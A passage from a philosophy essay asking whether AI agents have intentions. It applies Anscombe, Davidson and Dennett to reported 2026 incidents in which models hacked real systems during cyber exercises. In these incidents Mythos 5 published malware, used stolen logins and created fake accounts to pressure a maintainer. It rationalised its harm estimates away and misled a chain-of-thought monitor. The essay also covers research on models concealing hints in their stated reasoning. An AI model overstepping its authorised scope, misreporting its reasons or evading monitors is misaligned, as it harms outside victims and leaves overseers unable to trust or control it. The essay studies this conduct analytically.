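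An earlier definition tied intention to the best outcome that an agent's policy could lead to. Ward and colleagues object with a case in which the best outcome for a recommender is that the user falls asleep, which the recommender cannot influence. Under the earlier definition, the recommender intends the user to watch only when he falls asleep, which is backwards.

Their definition gives sensible answers about people too. The man at the pump would stop pumping if someone else were certain to poison the household, so he intends to poison it. He would carry on if the face-like shadow were certain to appear on the rockery anyway, so he doesn't intend to cast it. Duff similarly asked what Mrs Hyam would have done if Mrs Booth had already moved away. But the definition also implies, as Grisez holds, that the surgeon doesn't intend the baby's death, since the operation would be just as necessary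 if the baby were going to die anyway. Anyone who thinks Grisez is wrong about the surgeon will want a different definition.

Ward and colleagues use their definition to infer the intentions of AI systems, including language models, from their behaviour, without having to look for an inner item that matches the outcome. Defenders of the constitutive view should welcome this, but a thermostat would pass the same test, because it would switch the heating off if the room were going to be warm anyway. The definition helps us say what an agent intends once we have decided that it is an agent.

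Avoiding inner states is also harder than it seems. A program that doesn't register that the user will keep watching anyway will go on showing her cliffhangers. We therefore have to ask how it would choose if it did register this, and registering something sounds like an inner state.

Larry is a harder case for the definition. He wanted both a haircut and a bottle of cream soda, but he went to the barber only for the haircut. If he would have gone for either one alone, he would stay home only if he were guaranteed both, so the definition implies that he intended to get both. Ward and colleagues could reply that the soda should count for nothing because it didn't move him that day. But then we must already know what moved him, which Davidson thought only causes could explain.

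### A pattern and its place

Defenders of the constitutive view can object that no pattern of activations is an intention by itself. If researchers copied the "rabbit" pattern into a network that forecasts the weather, the same numbers would have nothing to do with rabbits. Even in Claude, the pattern might be active because the model is reading a story about a rabbit. Williams similarly says that a pattern may describe something while the model is processing a prompt and direct something once it starts to write. The "rabbit" pattern counts as a plan for a rhyme only because the model is writing a couplet. Anscombe likewise argued that nothing about a man considered by himself at one moment settles what he is intentionally doing.

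The objection is correct, but someone who defines intentions by their function can accept it. On that definition, a pattern that does something else in another network is a different state. The "rabbit" pattern can get its content from its role in the model's writing and still be a separate thing that researchers can suppress.

Friedman and Duede draw a more practical conclusion from the importance of context. They recommend studying how language models behave in many kinds of conversation, with different tools and instructions, before deciding what any inner pattern is for. They borrow an example from neuroscientists, who point out that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. In another example, researchers knew how certain fish respond to electrical signals that cover the whole body. The researchers learned that signals covering a smaller area come from prey only by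 watching the fish catch prey, and this led them to a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

This is good advice about where to start. But the researchers who studied the fish went on to look for the mechanism, and conduct alone may not answer some questions about intentions. Suppose a chatbot recommends the cheapest hotel in town, which also belongs to one of the chatbot company's sponsors, and says it chose the hotel for its price. Testing the chatbot with other hotels may show that either reason alone would have been enough. It would still be unclear which reason led to this recommendation, just as it was unclear in Larry's case.

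Suppressing the pattern for the sponsor might not show whether the sponsor influenced the recommendation, because the price alone could produce the same one. Researchers would have to trace which patterns contributed to the answer on this occasion. If only the pattern for the price did, they would have something close to what Davidson wanted, a fact about which reason caused the action. Nobody can yet trace this reliably for a whole conversation, but the rhyme experiment shows how the tracing might work in a small case.

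Causal influence isn't enough to make something an intention, since bending a clock's spring also changes what the clock does. Another weakness of injection is that it puts a network into states it never encountered in training, as Lindsey acknowledges. Researchers can tell that an injection has worked only by reading what the model writes next.

For these reasons it makes sense to study conduct and activations together. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, using a language model that had to cross a grid to reach a goal. They compared its moves with the best possible ones on grids of different sizes and examined its internal representations. If a model takes a wrong turn, its moves may not show whether it was heading for the wrong square or misrepresenting its own position. Researchers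 might be able to tell from its activations, once they have learned from its successful trips which patterns go with which squares.

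## Can an AI agent's intentions be read from what it does and says?

An AI agent is an AI system, often built on a language model, that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. Agents are better candidates for having intentions than a chatbot that answers one question, because they change things outside the conversation. They also leave a fuller record than people or animals do, because software logs every command they give and their chain of thought, the text in which the model works out what to do next.

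In 2026 investigators had to read such records to find out what several agents had been trying to do. The investigators do not mention Anscombe, so applying her tests to these agents goes beyond what they wrote.

### Break-ins during an exercise

AI companies test how well a model can hack by inventing a company, hiding secret information called the flag on one of its machines, and asking the model to break in and find it. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during such exercises. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Their instructions also did not specify which systems belonged to the exercise.

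Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, caused the incident that worried the company most. It decided to publish harmful software in a public repository, expecting a user at the fictional company to install it. It spent most of its session getting an account on the repository. Fifteen outside systems installed the software, and Mythos 5 used login details from one of them to enter a real security company's database. In its chain of thought, it mostly described all this as a simulation.

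### Anscombe's tests, one by one

If someone had interrupted Mythos 5 while it was trying to open an email account and asked it why, "To register with the repository" would have been a true answer. That answer gives a reason, rather than a cause or a piece of evidence. A navigation app's reasons are those of the company that made it, but this reason cannot be Anthropic's, because nobody there wanted Mythos 5 to publish anything. Anscombe's "Why?" therefore seems to apply to Mythos 5, at least as well as it applies to a cat stalking a bird.

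The answers also form an order of means and ends. Mythos 5 tried to get an email account so that it could register, to register so that it could publish the software, and to publish the software so that it could get the flag. When one way of opening an account failed, it tried another, and it continued for hundreds of steps. An observer needs this order to see how a search for a phone number was connected to a secret file.

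It is less clear where an AI agent's series of reasons ends. Anscombe thought such a series should end with something the agent sees as desirable. If a man says he wants a saucer of mud, we expect him to tell us what is good about having one. An AI agent can say that finding the flag is its task, but an employee who gives this kind of answer can usually add why she wants to keep her job. In replays, Anthropic's investigators told another model involved in the incidents, an internal research model, that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. It then gave up every time within four turns of finding that its target had gone offline. This looks more like carrying out an order than like wanting the flag.

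Anscombe's third test, whether the agent knows what it is doing without observation, is the hardest for an AI agent to pass. A long task produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the model periodically writes a summary that replaces the older record. After this "compaction", the model knows what it did earlier only from reading the summary.

But a person who reads a record is not always a spectator. Anscombe's shopper reads his list to decide what to put in the basket. A summary is like the shopper's list when it gives the next step, and like the detective's when it records which accounts have already failed. Between compactions, the agent also draws on more than the text, since its earlier activations still influence what it writes, as in the "bread" experiment.

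Anthropic's investigators paused the record of Mythos 5's session at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it had decided to publish the software, it said they might in up to 88 per cent of its answers. By the time it published, it almost never said so. After a later compaction the figure rose to about 40 per cent, although the model was still pursuing much the same plan. A person can know what she is doing and still be unsure of its effects. But if her view of those effects changed when somebody summarised her notes, we would suspect that she was relying on the notes.

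The remaining test is whether an agent corrects its action or its account of what it is doing when the two differ. AI agents often correct the action. When a program it wrote fails to run, an agent usually rewrites the program rather than deciding that it meant to write a broken one. Mythos 5 treated its failures to get the flag the same way.

The agent treated its own scruples differently. It had said that it would not take the next step if the target were real, and estimated the chance of that at 5 per cent. When the investigators asked why it was going ahead, it called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2 per cent. Across all the cases where it had admitted some chance of harm, it withdrew the admission in 56 per cent when asked this question, and stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7 per cent.

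If a shopper finds margarine in his basket and simply crosses out "butter" on his list, he cannot have been very determined to buy butter. Similarly, Mythos 5's corrections suggest that the aim of getting the flag guided its actions much more than a wish to spare real systems did. Using the test this way does not require believing anything the model says about itself.

### Solving an exercise or attacking a company?

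The break-ins could have been intentional as attempts to solve an exercise but not as attacks on real companies. The three models Anthropic studied in depth differ in this respect.

| Model | How it described its targets | What stopped it in replays |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | A real company that was part of the exercise | Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made it stop more often |
| Internal research model | Machines set up for other competitors | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real |
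| Mythos 5 | Parts of a simulated internet | A plain statement that the machine was on the public internet |

Opus 4.7 is the simplest case. It recognised that the company was real, but assumed that it was a permitted target because it had the same name as the fictional one and Opus 4.7 could reach it. If Opus 4.7 did anything intentionally, it intentionally attacked a real company, but it did not intentionally attack one without permission. It was like a man who saws a plank he knows is Smith's, wrongly believing that Smith has given him permission, when he could easily have asked.

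The internal research model eventually noticed a real company's name, declared the company out of bounds and stopped. We would expect this from someone who had made an honest mistake. But when the investigators replayed the session from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of replays, so its good behaviour may have been partly luck.

Mythos 5 is harder to classify. In July Anthropic said that Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. In September the company withdrew this explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. The investigators had meanwhile shown separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions, one at a time and without the rest of the session. The copies judged that 79 per cent of these results came from real systems. During the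 incident, the model had clearly stated this in its reasoning in only three cases, about 1 per cent.

The investigators also used a tool that turns the model's activations into sentences. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning called its surroundings simulated, the tool's sentences described those surroundings as real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool's output is sometimes made up. A more reliable tool would help, but even if it showed that the model represented the target as real, we would still have to ask what difference that made to its actions.

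To address that question, the investigators replayed the run from a point just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the software, adding signs that the internet was real. In about 88 per cent of replays, up from 11 per cent, the model said that the target might be real, but it went ahead about as often as before. It stopped trying to publish by the original route only when it was told outright that the machine was on the public internet. In 22 per cent of those replays, it looked for a simulated way to publish instead.

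If Mythos 5 had been set on attacking a real company, the plain statement would not have stopped it. If it had failed to realise that the target might be real, the weaker signs should have made more difference. It was more like a hunter who fires at something moving in the bushes without finding out what it is. If he hits a man, he did not intend to shoot a man, but he cannot claim that he was only shooting a deer. He intentionally shot at whatever was there. Similarly, if Mythos 5 did anything intentionally, it intentionally published harmful software without making sure that only simulated users could install it. Anthropic calls this recklessness, which is also the legal term for knowingly taking an unjustified risk.

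### What the model said and what it did

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July 2026. This time the testers had deliberately left internet access on. Mythos 5 submitted harmful code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of the 43 runs.

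Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the institute's researchers were at first unsure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action". This assumes that the agent came to understand at a particular moment. But Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* reports that Mythos 5 first ruled out a method because it would cause real harm, then went back and forth about whether it was in a simulation. Finally, it wrote that "the consequences are genuine" and continued the attack. By Anscombe's test, that sentence and the continued attack are the strongest evidence that Mythos 5 knew what it was doing under the worse description, at least when it wrote the sentence.

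The institute later investigated whether clearer information would have stopped the model. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) summarises the findings, and Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) give the details in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They took the summary that Mythos 5 was working from just before it submitted the code, and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then either let the model continue the task, with a program simulating the results of its actions, or asked it questions about its situation.

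With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But whenever the researchers let it continue, it attacked, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

In this experiment, Mythos 5's answers and its attacks came from separate continuations of the same text. The result therefore shows that the model could work out that the maintainer was real when someone asked, but not that it had done so in the replays where it attacked. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* took the result to mean that the model agreed an attack would be harmful and then went ahead. If so, it would have resembled a smoker who says that smoking is bad for her and then intentionally lights a cigarette. But when models did attack,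 their reasoning mentioned harm to real people in only 11 to 57 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

Melamed's distinction between expressing an intention and making an assertion about an action helps to explain the gap. When Mythos 5 is asked whether the maintainer is real, it assesses the situation much as an onlooker would. When it carries on with the task, it acts on a view of the situation that may leave out what an onlooker would notice. So what the model can say when asked does not seem to guide its actions, at least where harm to other people is concerned.

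A single line stopped Mythos 5 in Anthropic's replays, but the institute's 16 additions did not. One likely reason is that Anthropic's line was in the latest result the model had received, whereas the institute's additions were in a summary of earlier work. Anthropic's investigators also tried reminding the model to deal only with the systems named in its task. It stopped 90 per cent of the time when the reminder came last, but only 40 per cent of the time when it had taken three more turns after the reminder.

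Mythos 5 pursued the flag through almost 1,900 actions, but it could stop respecting a limit within three turns. It had something like a stable intention, in Bratman's sense, to get the flag, without a similarly stable intention to stay within bounds.

Other models differ from Mythos 5, but it is hard to tell how much. Järviniemi and colleagues ran 100 new scenarios in a simulated environment. Mythos 5 tried to deliver an attack on an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, Claude Opus 5 in 1 per cent, and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer Claude models were much more likely to suspect that they were being tested, and GPT-6 Astra usually wrote that the results of its actions were made up. A driver who keeps to the speed limit only where she suspects a camera has a different intention from one who always keeps to it, but we cannot tell them apart by watching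 them on a road with cameras.

### How far can we trust a stated reason?

Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic had already tested whether models give their real reasons. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), they asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hint might be a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, or a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer when it saw the hint, the hint had presumably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the model's chain of thought mentioned the hint.

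In such cases, Claude mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time on average and R1 39 per cent. Explanations that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained a model in six settings that rewarded it for choosing a wrong answer that a hint pointed to. The model learned to choose that answer more than 99 per cent of the time, but in five of the settings it mentioned the hint in fewer than 2 per cent of cases. It sometimes made up an elaborate argument for the wrong answer.

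People also misreport what influenced them. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40 per cent of the shoppers chose the pair on the far right and 12 per cent the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have affected them.

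A shopper may be wrong about why she preferred the right-hand pair of stockings and still be right that she was choosing stockings. The pair's position caused her preference without being her reason for it, and some of the hints may have influenced the models in the same way. Mistakes about what caused a choice matter more to Davidson, who thinks that a reason must be a cause, than to Anscombe, who asks what the agent is doing and what for. But the models that learned to choose rewarded answers are a problem for Anscombe too, because they wrote as if they were trying to answer correctly while their choices followed the reward.

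Later work suggests that written reasoning is more informative when a model needs it to complete a task. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) gave models harmful tasks that were too difficult to do without writing out the steps. The models struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor unless they had considerable help. Using a multiple-choice hint requires no such steps, so a model can easily do it without mentioning the hint. Mythos 5 could hardly have pursued its plan for hours without writing down what it was trying to do, and it did so openly in its record.

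The record is wrong about whether the plan was acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though human programmers use such assistants all the time. All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack permissible. An honest but poor reasoner would presumably make some mistakes in the other direction.

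Mythos 5 also answered differently when told that its operators would not see the reply. Anthropic found that it acknowledged possible harm 27 per cent of the time in that case, compared with 13 per cent in ordinary answers. The company also tested an AI monitor that reads chains of thought for signs of dangerous behaviour. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the surroundings were simulated.

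We should therefore treat an agent's statements of its aims differently from its excuses. If an agent writes that it is opening an account to publish something, we can check this against what it does once it has the account. If it writes that nobody real will suffer, it is more like Anscombe's man at the pump, who says he is only doing his job. We should accept such an excuse only if it fits the rest of what the speaker does.

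### Is prediction enough?

Daniel Dennett's intentional stance seems to avoid these difficulties. Anyone who adopts it works out which beliefs and desires a system ought to have, given its situation and purposes, and uses them to predict what it will do. If the predictions are reliable and nothing simpler does as well, Dennett thinks the system really has those beliefs and desires. In *Brainstorms* (1978) he recalls a programmer who complained that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This was a true and useful description of how the program played, although no line of its code stated it.

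The stance works well for much of what Mythos 5 did. If we suppose that it wants the flag, we can predict that it will look for another way to register when one fails. It is harder to predict what it will do after learning that a target is real. That depends on how plainly this was stated and how many turns ago, and what the model does may differ from what it says. We could attribute to the model a set of beliefs complicated enough to cover all this, but they would read more like a list of experimental results than a point of view. Dennett could accept this, because he thinks that systems can have beliefs and intentions to varying degrees.

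The British philosopher Jennifer Hornsby objects to how the intentional stance treats explanations by reasons. In a 2000 essay, she defended a distinction Dennett had drawn in 1969 between explaining what a person does and explaining how the person's parts work. If a woman snatches her hand from a stove, "because it hurts" explains what *she* did, while an account of her nerves explains how parts of her body worked. Hornsby thinks Dennett later gave up this distinction, since he was willing to take the same stance toward people, thermostats and parts of brains. In her view, this turns explanations by reasons into a tool for predicting behaviour, when they are supposed to tell us what moved someone to act.

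Hornsby's objection is convincing about people. When the woman says she is opening the window because it is stuffy, she is not offering the best available prediction of her own movements. For AI agents, the objection shows that successful prediction does not settle whether the reasons we attribute to an agent are anyone's reasons. But Hornsby's distinction does not tell us how to find out. An investigator deciding whether to let an agent run again can use the intentional stance without answering that question, so long as she checks her predictions against what the agent does and not only what it says.

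### Persons, agents and the law

Courts usually decide whose act something was before they decide what that party intended. Siraganian's argument that software without intentions is not an agent also counts against making an AI system a legal person, since nobody would hold the rights or owe the duties. She came to the subject by studying corporations, and her book *Modernism and the Meaning of Corporate Persons* (2020) traces how American judges and writers struggled to say whether a corporation, once it had legal rights, could intend anything.

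Her conclusion is easier to defend for Siri than for Mythos 5, to which Anscombe's "Why?" does seem to apply. But even if an AI agent has intentions, it does not follow that it should be a legal person. A cat intends to catch a bird, but nobody thinks it should be able to sign a contract. Treating the agent as the legal culprit would also let the company that built it and the people who ran it blame something that has no money to pay damages and that prison would not deter.

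The American legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin also deny that AI systems have intentions, but they are more worried about what happens when liability depends on intention. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), they point out that companies could then escape responsibility by giving work to software. For example, a newspaper that knowingly prints a false accusation may be liable for defamation, but on their view a chatbot that makes one up doesn't know that it is false.

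They propose that courts use objective standards. A court could presume that an actor intends the foreseeable results of what it does, as courts sometimes do with people, or it could ask whether the conduct was reasonable. The people and companies that design and use the systems would be responsible, and delegating a task to software would not lower the standard of care.

Ayres and Balkin's approach would suit the case of Opus 4.7. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, someone who gains access to a computer without permission commits the basic hacking offence only if he knows he has no permission. A human tester who made Opus 4.7's mistake might have a defence, and a prosecutor would find it very hard to apply the requirement to a model. Under Ayres and Balkin's approach, a court would ask what a careful tester would have done. She would have checked that the company was part of the exercise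 before attacking it, and a careful organiser would have made sure the exercise had no connection to the internet.

This proposal is compatible with both views of intention. Someone who thinks intentions are inner states can say that courts should do without evidence of intentions when they cannot find any. A follower of Anscombe can add that objective standards already rely on a description of what the agent did, which may include the agent's purpose.

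A court cannot identify some wrongs without saying what the act was for. Opening several accounts on a website is usually harmless, but it is deception if an agent does it to make a maintainer think several people support a change. To say what the accounts were for, a court would not need to establish what the model felt or believed about the maintainer. It could start with the order in which the agent opened the accounts, posted from them and asked for approval, much as Duff's jurors could work out what Mrs Hyam was trying to do from her journey and the petrol.
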